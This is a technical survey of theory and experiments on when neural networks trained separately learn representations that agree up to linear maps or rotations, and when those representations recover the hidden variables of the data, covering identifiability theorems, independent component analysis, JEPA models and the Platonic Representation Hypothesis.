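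The researchers then found the rigid motion that best matched the two sets of codes and measured the remaining error. The error shrank as the measured L did. They fitted a curve proportional to √(L + L²) plus a constant, which is close to the form of the bound, and found the pattern consistent with the theorem. The autoencoders didn't reconstruct the digits perfectly, but the theorem doesn't require them to. Training a separate autoencoder for each digit gave similar results. In the main experiment, they discarded 11 of the 60 runs because the reconstructions were poor.

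The agreement at α = 1 is unsurprising because the network is then linear, and its best code is the projection onto the plane that captures as much of the pictures' squared length as possible, which is normally unique up to rotation. The results at intermediate values of α are more informative. The method would also be hard to apply to a large model because it estimated the distortion at each code from ten random directions. In two dimensions, ten directions come close to the most and least stretched ones, but in 768 dimensions they would almost certainly miss them.

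### Pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues also compared four pairs of existing models. For each pair they fitted three maps from one model's vectors to the other's: a permutation of the coordinates with optional sign flips, a rigid motion with one overall scale factor, and an unrestricted linear map. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between two vectors.

| Pair | Layer | Theorem it bears on | Permutation | Rigid motion | Linear map |
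|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Pythia-160M | Last, before the unembeddings | Last-layer | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two masked autoencoders | Encoder output, averaged over patches | Inner-layer | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Small and base masked autoencoders from the CheXpert pair | Encoder output, averaged over patches | Inner-layer | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| Two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier | Last, before the class weights | Last-layer | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

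A masked autoencoder hides parts of a picture and learns to fill in the missing pixels. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for a pixel is its average value over all pictures that match the visible parts. That average is unique, so all optimal networks produce the same outputs, and a nonlinear decoder maps the encoder's vectors to those outputs. The inner-layer theorem is therefore relevant to these two rows. But Nelson and colleagues did not report L for the decoders, so the theorem can't be used to predict a specific error. The decoder also receives a vector for every patch, while the comparison uses the average of those vectors.

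Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the Pythia runs as excellent, but the table gives weaker support. The linear error would be zero if the two runs had equal probabilities, and it is 0.131 of the largest distance. We can't tell how good that is without the error of a trivial map that sends every input to the mean vector. Compared with the permutation, the linear map removes 40% of the error for Pythia and 54% for ResNet-18, but 82% and 78% for the masked autoencoders, for which the theory guarantees least.

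For Pythia, the rigid motion fits nearly as well as the linear map, but for the first pair of masked autoencoders its error is three times the linear map's. Theory would suggest the reverse, since only the inner-layer theorem predicts a rotation. Part of the linear map's advantage may come from fitting noise, because it has about twice as many parameters as a rotation.

### Rotations between runs of Pythia

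*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that representations from different training runs are related by approximately a rotation at earlier layers too. It compares nine training runs of Pythia 70M at seven points in the network, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. When a sparse autoencoder trained on one run was applied to another, its reconstructions were worse than simply using the mean vector at every layer from the second block onward. After one rotation was fitted for each pair of runs at each layer, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

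The author's post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, describes a control that weakens this evidence. The sparse autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance. A high score after rotation therefore shows that the rotated vectors have a similar overall distribution, but is weak evidence that both runs represent the same text by the same vector. Measuring the regression error between paired vectors would test that directly.

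In the post, the fitted rotations also look uniformly random. We would expect this from the undoing construction, because each layer of a transformer reads and writes its vectors through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation, and random starting weights favour no direction. The optimiser and the normalisation layers can disturb this symmetry, but the symmetry itself does not give two runs the same axes.

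### Why training might leave only a rotation

If equal outputs still allow inner layers to be bent arbitrarily, something else must keep those layers close to rotations of each other. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) identified one candidate in two-layer networks with no nonlinear functions, which compute W₂W₁x and are simple enough to solve exactly. W₂ can undo any invertible matrix applied after W₁, so the hidden vectors can change greatly without affecting the output. This let them choose an optimal network whose hidden vectors for a set of items formed the outline of an elephant.

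If we also require the weights to have the smallest possible sum of squares, the freedom shrinks to a rotation or reflection. With a single hidden unit and w₂w₁ = 4, for example, the weights (8, 0.5), (4, 1) and (2, 2) compute the same function, but their sums of squares are 64.25, 17 and 8. The minimum is at (2, 2) or (−2, −2), so only the sign remains free. Weight decay penalises this sum during training, which pushes ordinary networks towards such solutions.

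Braun and colleagues also proved that, in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the task, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. They found similar behaviour in simulations of nonlinear networks. Networks may therefore have similar inner layers more because of a shared pressure towards small or robust weights than because they compute the same function.

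### Choosing the axes with independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, the method from which identifiability theory grew, can remove some of the remaining rotation. Nelson and colleagues apply it to each model separately, in two steps. They first whiten the vectors with a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. If f = A f′ and the covariance matrices are Σ and Σ′ = A⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀ, the whitened vectors are related by U = Σ^(−1/2) A Σ′^(1/2). Multiplying out gives UUᵀ = I, so whitening turns any invertible linear relation into a rotation or reflection.

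The second step rotates each whitened cloud until its coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. Suppose the cloud consists of the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The coordinates take two values along the axes but three along the diagonals, where the middle value is twice as common as each of the others, which is closer to a bell curve. The method therefore picks axes parallel to the sides, however the square is rotated in the second model. Only the order and signs of the coordinates remain undetermined. If the cloud were Gaussian, it would look the same in every direction and the method could not determine the rotation.

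Nelson and colleagues proved a bound on how much this procedure can amplify small errors. If two models agree up to an invertible linear map with error ε, then after both steps they agree up to order and signs, with error at most Kε + K′ε². The coordinates need not be independent, but the best rotation must be clearly better than nearby ones. The constants K and K′ grow when some direction has little variance, because whitening magnifies errors there.

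They measured the method's benefit on a scale where the best permutation scores 0% and the best rigid motion scores 100%.

| Pair | Error after independent component analysis | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Pythia-160M | 0.202 | 25% |
| Two masked autoencoders | 0.145 | 59% |
| Small and base masked autoencoders | 0.175 | 38% |
| Two runs of ResNet-18 | 0.312 | 40% |

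The 59% is a substantial share because the method finds each model's axes without using the other model, whereas the rigid motion uses both models' vectors for the same inputs. For Pythia, the error fell only from 0.219 to 0.202, and the coordinates of the two language models still matched poorly. Matching axes do not establish that the models' coordinates correspond to the variables that generated the data.

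## When agreement between models also means recovering the true hidden variables

Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if all its optimal training runs give the same representation, up to a stated set of transformations such as invertible linear maps. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal run recovers, up to those transformations, the hidden variables that generated the data, such as the position, size and colour of an object in a picture. Both definitions can allow a fixed amount of error.

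Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but not the reverse. If the hidden variables of an input form a vector z, and two models have embeddings f(x) = Az and f′(x) = A′z with A and A′ invertible, then f(x) = AA′⁻¹ f′(x).

Suppose photographs show a thermometer in a bowl of porridge, and the only hidden variable is z, the difference from the ideal temperature in tens of degrees. People label each photograph "just right" or "not right", and the log-odds of "just right" are 1 − z². One model has the embedding 1 − z² and a shifted unembedding of 1. Another has the embedding 2(1 − z²) and a shifted unembedding of 0.5. Both models give the correct log-odds, and their embeddings differ only by a factor of two. But both give the same embedding to porridge that is ten degrees too hot and porridge that is ten degrees too cold, so neither embedding determines z. If people instead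 labelled the porridge "too hot" or "too cold", and the log-odds of "too hot" were 2z, every optimal model's embedding would be a multiple of z.

The proof of the identifiability theorem showed that Lᵀf(x) = r(x), where r(x) contains the log ratios of the output probabilities and L contains the shifted unembeddings. If the data's log ratios are linear in the hidden variables z, so that r(x) = Wz for some matrix W, then f(x) = L⁻ᵀWz is also linear in them. Showing that models that agree also recover the hidden variables therefore requires an assumption about how the world produces its outputs.

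### A world with the form of a softmax model

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, supply such an assumption for classifiers. They imagine that pictures arise as follows:

- Each class c has a vector v_c of length 1 in d dimensions. The differences between these vectors span all d dimensions, and all classes are equally common.
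- Each picture of class c has a hidden vector z, also of length 1, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on a sphere. A larger κ packs the vectors more tightly around v_c.
- An unknown continuous function turns z into the picture x, and different hidden vectors always give different pictures.

Since x determines z, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class:

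p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), where the sum runs over all classes c′.

This is the softmax formula with z in place of the embedding and κ v_c in place of the unembedding. The world therefore has the form of a softmax model, and it meets the diversity condition because z can lie anywhere on the sphere. A trained classifier of width d that reaches the lowest possible loss has the same probabilities as the world. The identifiability theorem, with the world as the second model, then gives f(x) = Az. Reizinger and colleagues prove this directly by comparing the same log ratios.

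The assumption of equally common classes is easy to relax. Unequal frequencies add a constant to each log ratio, and a model with bias terms can account for it.

They prove a similar result for a method that gives each training picture and its altered copies a unique label. Pictures of the same class have the same distribution of z, so their labels get the same unembedding at the optimum. They conclude that almost any classification task is enough to recover the hidden variables. But the task must have log ratios that are linear in z. Labelling porridge as "just right" or not fails this condition, because the log ratio rises and then falls with temperature.

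### How well trained classifiers recover known variables

Reizinger and colleagues simulated this process with 100 classes and trained classifiers on 1,000 samples. The table gives the share of variance in the true variables that a linear map from the embedding explained on held-out data.

| Dimensions | Distribution of the hidden vectors | κ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | von Mises–Fisher | 10 | 99.8% |
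| 10 | von Mises–Fisher | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | von Mises–Fisher | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | von Mises–Fisher | 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | Normal | – | 99.6% |
| 5 | Laplace | – | 85.4% |

The first four rows satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data, yet recovery is poor in two of them. The theorem concerns the exact optimum with unlimited data, and 1,000 samples are few for 20 dimensions. At κ = 50 the log ratios between classes are five times as large as at κ = 10, so most classes have a probability near zero for most samples. Cross-entropy hardly penalises errors in such small probabilities, which may be why the embedding deviates from a linear map. The normal distribution violates the assumptions, but recovery is almost as good as in the best case, so the exact distribution isn't essential.

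They also trained networks to classify the objects in five standard sets of images, mostly renderings, whose creators recorded the position, size or viewing angle of each object. They used a linear map to predict these variables from each network's 512-dimensional vectors. For the size of objects in the dataset Shapes3D, the correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.99 with a convolutional network's vectors and 0.21 with the raw pixels. For the vertical position of objects in real photographs of a robot arm, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.44, respectively.

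The theorem does not predict most of this success. dSprites contains only three shapes, so a classifier of shapes has an effective complexity of at most 2. A shape's position doesn't change which shape it is, so position should not affect the true log ratios. Yet a linear map recovered horizontal and vertical position with a correlation of 0.99. The network must be storing this information in dimensions that its logits don't need. An untrained network might store it too, but for these datasets Reizinger and colleagues compared the trained networks only with raw pixels.

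### Rank decides whether recovery is linear

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) drops the sphere assumption and keeps only the linear log ratios. It assumes that the true probabilities are softmax(Wz), where z holds the n hidden variables and W has a row for each output and a column for each hidden variable. The world's effective complexity, r, is the rank of W after subtracting the average row from every row.

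If the model's width d is at least r, every optimal embedding has the form

f(x) = Az + ν(x),

where A has rank r and ν(x) has no effect on the logits. This matches the earlier result for models with unused dimensions, with the world again as the second model. If d is smaller than r, the optimal embedding is generally a nonlinear function of z. A linear map into too few dimensions sends some inputs with different true probabilities to the same point. A nonlinear embedding can move each of them towards the point that predicts its own outputs best, which lowers the loss.

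Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with r = 8 and widths from 2 to 10. At widths below 8, a nonlinear encoder reached a lower KL divergence than a linear one for all three distributions of hidden variables. At widths of 8 or more, the KL divergence was close to zero for both encoders.

Two models that are both too narrow may still agree with each other if the best approximation is unique. They would then share a distorted version of the hidden variables, so they would be statistically but not structurally identifiable. Language models may well be too narrow in this sense. The Pythia models use almost all of their dimensions, whereas a model wider than r would have some to spare. This evidence is only suggestive, because training could also fill spare dimensions with noise that slightly affects the logits.

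### From mixtures to individual variables

Even when recovery is linear, each coordinate of the embedding can mix several hidden variables. *DSReg* (2026) notes that if one coordinate mixes an object's position with the lighting, a model can still predict the scene, but a controller that changes this coordinate to move the object also changes the lighting.

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions that remove the mixing. One applies when d, r and n are equal, and requires non-negative, exponentially distributed hidden variables and a non-negative embedding. The learned embedding must also have the smallest average squared length among optimal embeddings with a fixed within-class variance. Each of its coordinates then corresponds to exactly one hidden variable. In simulations, this happened when the embedding ended in rectified units and the hidden variables were sparse and non-negative.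 Alignment got much worse when the hidden variables could be negative.

The other set of conditions covers cases with more hidden variables than effective dimensions, provided that few variables are active at once. Suppose three hidden variables produce a two-dimensional embedding, and the columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The embedding (1, 1) could come from z = (0, 0, 1) or z = (1, 1, 0), but if at most one variable is active, only (0, 0, 1) is possible. In general, if at most k variables are active, recovery is unique when A maps no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero. This is because the difference between two distinct solutions would be such a vector.

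This argument assumes that we know A, which we don't for a real network. Zhou and Klindt found that the recovery method reconstructed the true variables almost perfectly when it was trained on them. But when it was trained without them, as a sparse autoencoder is, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and fell as more became active.

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic or tense, generate both the text so far and the next token. They derive that the embedding is approximately linear in the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities:

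f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b, where the bracket lists all combinations of concepts.

Besides the diversity condition, the result requires that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that p(c | y), the distribution of concepts given a token alone, is nearly the same for different tokens. This last condition keeps the error small, but it also shrinks the linear term, because the entries of A depend on the same differences between tokens. The theorem does not show that the linear term is larger than the error.

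In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to undo the mixing by A. Many sets of concepts would give the same embeddings, especially if there are more concepts than dimensions, so they too assume that only a few concepts are active in any given text.

### Recovering a Gaussian world without labels

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method with no outputs and no softmax. The model takes two views of the same thing, such as two nearby frames of a video, and learns to give them similar vectors. To stop the model from giving every input the same vector, LeJEPA also pushes the distribution of the vectors towards a Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1.

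Their theorem assumes that the d hidden variables have this same Gaussian distribution, and that the second view has the hidden vector

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. An unknown invertible function turns z into the input. Among all functions f whose vectors have the required Gaussian distribution, the mean squared distance between f(x) and f(x′) is at least 2(1 − ρ)d. It equals this minimum only when f(x) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q.

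The proof splits each coordinate of f, as a function of z, into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 for a linear function of z, 0.81 for a purely quadratic one and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Because the variance of each coordinate is fixed, lowering the distance means raising the correlation, which any nonlinear part reduces. The best coordinates are therefore linear, and Q must then be a rotation or reflection to give the required distribution.

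Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. They consider worlds whose hidden variables are independent and have the same distribution in both views. Each variable's new value is a function of its old value plus independent noise. In this class, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian. Independent component analysis fails for Gaussian variables because of their rotational symmetry. The same symmetry prevents Q from being determined here, so LeJEPA doesn't recover individual variables. *DSReg* proposes removing this ambiguity by adding a condition on how the variables depend on one another.

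*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) assumes that the errors in predicting one hidden state from another are Gaussian, but leaves the overall distribution of the hidden variables open. A model that matches those predictions then recovers the variables up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

A real model only approaches the minimum. Suppose its loss exceeds the minimum by δ (adjusted for the total variance of its vectors), and its covariance matrix differs from the identity by ε, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

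E‖f(x) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

With 768 dimensions, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, a loss 1% above the minimum guarantees an error of at most 11% of the total variance. At 4% above the minimum, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The loss must therefore be very close to the minimum, but this bound is still far more usable than the one for inner layers in the previous section.

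In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from the model's vectors explained over 99.9% of the variance in up to 2,048 hidden variables. A harder test used a simulated robot arm with two joints. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process with ρ = 0.99, a linear map from the vectors explained 95% of the variance in the angles. They then used movements from a trained control policy, which violate several of the assumptions. At the best spacing between frames, a linear map explained 80% of the variance in one angle and 78% in the other. A linear map from the angles to the vectors never explained more than 50% of the variance in the vectors.

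### Can anyone check the assumptions?

For natural images and text, nobody knows the hidden variables, and we can't determine them from the data alone. In the porridge example, porridge is labelled "too hot" or "too cold" with log-odds of 2z. Someone who takes w = z³ as the true variable can describe the same photographs and labels, with log-odds of 2∛w. The embedding is linear in z and not in w only because the labels' log-odds are linear in z. We can use the theorem to predict which description the embedding will match, but we need a reason from outside the theorem to think that description is the true one. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations alone can't show whether the world's variables are Gaussian. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process perhaps a philosophical question.

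Some variables clearly don't fit the assumption that hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Reizinger and colleagues note that the set of possible orientations of an object has a different shape, and they left periodic variables out of their tests on rendered images.

The results that use cross-entropy also require an exact optimum. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two softmax models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their embeddings are far from linearly related. If one of the models generated the data, a classifier can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss without recovering the hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues' error bound avoids this problem because their loss is a squared distance between vectors, which penalises every nonlinear part in proportion to its variance.

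Defenders of the theory can point to Reizinger and colleagues' simulations and image datasets, where the true variables are known and linear recovery does occur. Nelson and colleagues also proved that an autoencoder followed by independent component analysis approximately recovers the hidden variables, up to order and sign. The variables must be independent and not Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and neither its decoder nor the process that turns variables into data may distort distances much. A white square that slides across a black picture satisfies the last condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square can also grow, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the condition holds only approximately.

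They tested this on four image datasets with known variables, scoring from 0 to 1 how far each coordinate tracks a single variable. On average, independent component analysis raised the score of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. However, they used the true variables to choose the amount of weight decay, which is impossible when they are unknown. On MPI3D, the one dataset of real photographs, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, and a specialised method reached 0.51.

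For natural photographs, the closest substitute for the true variables is ImageNet-X, in which people marked how each picture differs from a typical one, for example in brightness, texture or shape. Reizinger and colleagues found that linear classifiers could predict most of these labels better than chance from networks trained on ImageNet, though some labels, such as "darker", were also predictable from untrained networks or raw pixels. On nine of the labels, Klindt and colleagues found an average accuracy of 67.7% from LeJEPA's vectors and 55.5% from raw pixels, compared with 50% for guessing. Reizinger and colleagues point out that these labels are probably not the variables that generated the pictures, so modest accuracy neither confirms nor refutes linear recovery.

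## Why models of images and models of text might converge

If a model of images and a model of text both recovered the same hidden variables, their representations would agree even though neither was trained on the other's data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related idea, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a common representation, which it describes as a statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows, which here correspond to images and sentences.

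In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish a weak reading of convergence, that models come to share the same statistics, from a strong one, that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that similarity between models can't establish the strong reading.

Huh and colleagues suggest three informal reasons for convergence. The more tasks a model must solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Deep networks favour simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow. The first two reasons assume that models trained on different data share a best representation. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this assumption in an idealised world.

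### The mutual-information argument

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed time of each other. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a randomly drawn co-occurring pair is (a, b), and P(a) the overall frequency of a in such pairs. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

It is zero if a and b co-occur as often as chance predicts, and positive if they co-occur more often.

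Suppose the three possible events are the appearance of a dog, a ball or a ship, and 24 ordered pairs of events have the counts below. Each event has a frequency of one third, so we would expect 2.67 pairs per cell by chance. The PMI of a pair is log(count / 2.67).

| | Dog | Ball | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 pairs, PMI 0.41 | 3 pairs, PMI 0.12 | 1 pair, PMI −0.98 |
| Ball | 3 pairs, PMI 0.12 | 4 pairs, PMI 0.41 | 1 pair, PMI −0.98 |
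| Ship | 1 pair, PMI −0.98 | 1 pair, PMI −0.98 | 6 pairs, PMI 0.81 |

When a contrastive model receives an event x, an event y turns up as the true partner with probability P(y | x) and as a random distractor with probability P(y). The best estimate of the chance that y is the partner is therefore proportional to P(y | x) / P(y), and the logarithm of this ratio is PMI(x, y). If one network f computes the vectors for both x and y, then at the optimum

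f(x)·f(y) = PMI(x, y) + c(x).

Swapping x and y changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so c(x) = c(y), and c is the same constant for all events. In the example, setting c = 0.98 makes each inner product equal to the logarithm of the pair's count. The vectors (1.11, 0.38, 0) for the dog, (1.11, −0.38, 0) for the ball and (0, 0, 1.34) for the ship have these inner products.

Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and that different events never produce the same one. Pictures then co-occur exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so the table is the same for both, with different labels. An image model and a text model that both reach the optimum have the same inner products, up to a constant. The constant disappears from the distances between vectors:

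‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = log [P(a, a) P(b, b) / P(a, b)²].

In both models, the dog is therefore 0.76 from the ball and 1.78 from the ship.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 images, then arranged the colours so that a higher PMI meant a shorter distance. The layout roughly matched one based on human colour perception and layouts built from two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Colours are a favourable case, though, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so co-occurrence in images follows perceived similarity almost automatically.

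### Whether such vectors exist

A squared distance can't be negative, so some worlds have no exact solution. If a knife and a fork appear together three times as often as two knives or two forks do, the formula gives a squared distance of log(1/9), or −2.2. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if each event co-occurs with itself often enough, and different events co-occur no more often than chance and at similar rates. The required self-co-occurrence grows with a factor of e^(Nδ), where N is the number of events and δ is the spread of the PMI between different events. With 1,000 events and a spread of 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they call it somewhat strict.

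Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise further objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. One is another form of the softmax bottleneck. Embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions, and they know of no evidence that a PMI table with billions of rows has a rank that low. They also note that some contrastive models learn the scale of their scores during training, which changes the optimum.

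The argument also requires the two models to have the same objective. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) study a small contrastive model in which two objectives lead to different increasing functions of the same quantity. With large samples, models trained with the two objectives agree on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves.

### When only a rotation remains

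If two sets of points have the same pairwise distances, they differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection. This is a closer match than linear equivalence, and it holds because the same network produces both vectors in each inner product, as in deep metric learning.

A language model has separate embeddings and unembeddings. Its logit for a token y in context x is log p(y | x) plus a term that is the same for all tokens, and log p(y | x) is the PMI of x and y plus the log of y's frequency. A language model therefore also encodes PMI, but between contexts and tokens. To compare it with an image model, we need the inner products between contexts, f(x)·f(x′), which the map f → A f can change.

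Normalisation limits this freedom. Before scoring, many language models rescale the final vector to a fixed length and then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which we can count as part of the unembedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that a linear layer after such a rescaling can compensate for rotating the vectors or scaling them uniformly, but not for stretching them by different amounts in different directions. The same reasoning applies to two models that assign equal probabilities. If f = A f′ and all embeddings in both models have the same length, A must preserve the length of every embedding. If the embeddings are varied enough, A is then a rotation or reflection.

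This still requires equal probabilities, so it can't explain why the representations of two models with different outputs would differ only by a rotation. For that case, the Jacobian-space paper conjectures that if models trained on different views of the same world learn the same relations among concepts, their inner products agree, and so their representations differ only by a rotation. The paper does not test this.

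### From one kind of data to two

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learns to match images with their captions. Its image encoder corresponds to f and its text encoder to g. If two such models assign the same probabilities to the same pairs and meet the diversity condition, their image encoders differ only by a linear map, and their text encoders differ only by a linear map and a constant shift.

The theorem doesn't relate an image encoder to the text encoder it was trained with. Suppose a model without length normalisation gives a photograph and its caption the same vector, (1, 1). If A doubles the first coordinate of every image vector, an equivalent model halves the first coordinate of every text vector to keep the probabilities unchanged. It gives the photograph the vector (2, 1) and the caption (0.5, 1).

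A model trained only on images and a language model have no outputs in common. One might predict missing patches and the other the next token, so the theorem's premise, p(y | x) = p′(y | x), can't be stated for them and the theorem doesn't apply. An argument that their representations agree has to start with a set of events that both kinds of data describe and a rule that matches each picture with a sentence.

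In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) make this precise for joint-embedding models such as LeJEPA. They call the two views that such a model learns to represent alike, for instance two photographs of one scene, a positive pair. They assume that

- the world has finitely many states, and each kind of data shows every state in a different way,
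- positive pairs link the same states with the same probabilities in both kinds of data, and
- the optimum is unique up to rotation.

The image model and the text model then solve the same minimisation problem with different names for the states, so their solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection.

They prove the third assumption for models that minimise the squared distance between paired vectors while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best coordinates are then the leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix, after scaling for frequency. In the three-event world, the relevant eigenvalues are 0.625 and 0.125. The best one-dimensional embedding uses the eigenvector for 0.625, which places the dog and the ball at 0.71 and the ship at −1.41, or at the same values with the signs flipped.

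The solution is unique only because the eigenvalues differ. Suppose that people rarely write about dogs and balls together, so that in text each event has six pairs with itself and one with each of the others. Both eigenvalues are then 0.625, and every one-dimensional embedding with the right mean and variance is optimal, so one text model could separate the ship from the other events while another separated the dog.

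The contrastive argument also fails when the tables differ. In a contrastive text model with the second table, every two events would be 1.89 apart, whereas in the image model the dog is 0.76 from the ball. Bangachev and colleagues object more generally that PMI may differ between datasets and kinds of data. For joint-embedding models of the type above, Balestriero and LeCun bound the resulting disagreement by a multiple of the difference between the two co-occurrence matrices, divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue the model uses and the next one. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the disagreement was never more than 18% of the bound.

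A common set of outputs can make image classifiers and language models partly agree. The Jacobian-space paper compared language models with 19 classifiers trained on ImageNet without any text. For each class or word, it computed the direction in an inner layer that most raises that output's score, then fitted one rotation between the classifier's directions and the language model's. On classes left out of the fit, the directions raised the right class or word in all 437 pairs of models, whether they were rotated from classifier to language model or the reverse. Their effect was only 20% to 23% as large as that of the receiving model's own directions. The same method found no such agreement for image models trained without labels. ImageNet's classes are nouns that people chose from a dictionary, so even a classifier that never sees text learns distinctions that language already makes.

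### What captions leave out

The one-to-one assumption is false for real pictures and captions. The caption "a dog" can describe photographs of both a brown dog and a white one, so a text model has one vector where an image model may have two, and no rotation can turn one point into two. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, asking whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that models should agree only up to a limit set by the information that images and text share.

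A first test used a language model to summarise detailed image descriptions into captions of several lengths. The representations of language models agreed better with those of image models when the captions were longer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that this agreement levels off below the agreement between two models of the same kind of data.

Each kind of data also adds its own details, such as the wording of a caption or the position of a camera. Balestriero and LeCun measure the fraction ρ of an embedding that the scene alone explains. For two embeddings, each with k uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, they prove that the mean squared error between the two after the best rotation is at least 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ is the smaller of the two embeddings' fractions.

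One experiment trained the same text encoder in three ways on captions of Flickr photographs, five per photograph, and compared its top 32 directions with those of DINOv2, an image model trained without text. In this comparison, an error of 64 would mean the two embeddings were unrelated.

| Training of the text encoder | ρ | Lowest possible error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair different captions of one photograph | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
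| Pair altered copies of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Predict the next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The order is as the theorem predicts, but even with the best encoder, about half of the possible error remains. DINOv2 probably contributes to this, because its positive pairs are crops of the same photograph and so share lighting and viewpoint.

The first method also uses information that a text corpus lacks, namely which captions describe the same photograph. In their larger experiments on web data, Balestriero and LeCun used three texts for each image, two of them written by an automatic captioner that had seen the image. When they used only the original text and a paraphrase written without the image, the neighbour overlap with DINOv2 fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Their results show that image and text models can agree more closely if someone supplies matching pairs, but are weaker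 evidence that models trained separately on ordinary data will converge.

### Selection by the optimiser

All the arguments so far derive agreement between models from properties of the optimum. The agreement might instead come from the training algorithm, which might reach similar solutions among many equally good ones. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, by Ziyin and Chuang (2025), explains a theorem of this kind that first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025).

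The theorem covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of trainable matrices. Each network sits between two fixed invertible matrices that represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Both learn to predict the same targets from the same data, but each receives the data through a different invertible linear map, which represents a different kind of data. The targets are a linear function of the data plus noise that doesn't depend on the input.

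Most optimal solutions don't agree, because a later layer can undo any invertible matrix that an earlier one applies. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each small batch of examples. With a small step size, it approximately minimises the loss plus a multiple of the average squared gradient for single examples, so it favours the optimal solutions with the smallest gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that at every such solution, each trainable layer of one network agrees with each trainable layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale.

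An example with two coordinates shows how the choice works. The first network sees (x₁, x₂) and the second sees (x₁, 4x₂). Both must output (x₁, x₂), and x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1. Suppose that the hidden layer contains (h₁x₁, h₂x₂), which the last layer divides by h₁ and h₂. The outputs are the same for any nonzero h₁ and h₂. The average squared gradient is proportional to

S (1/h₁² + 1/h₂²) + 2 (h₁² + h₂²),

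where S is the sum of the variances of the inputs, 2 for the first network and 17 for the second. The minimum is at h₁ = h₂ = (S/2)^(1/4), which gives (1, 1) in the first network and (1.71, 1.71) in the second. The hidden vectors differ only in scale.

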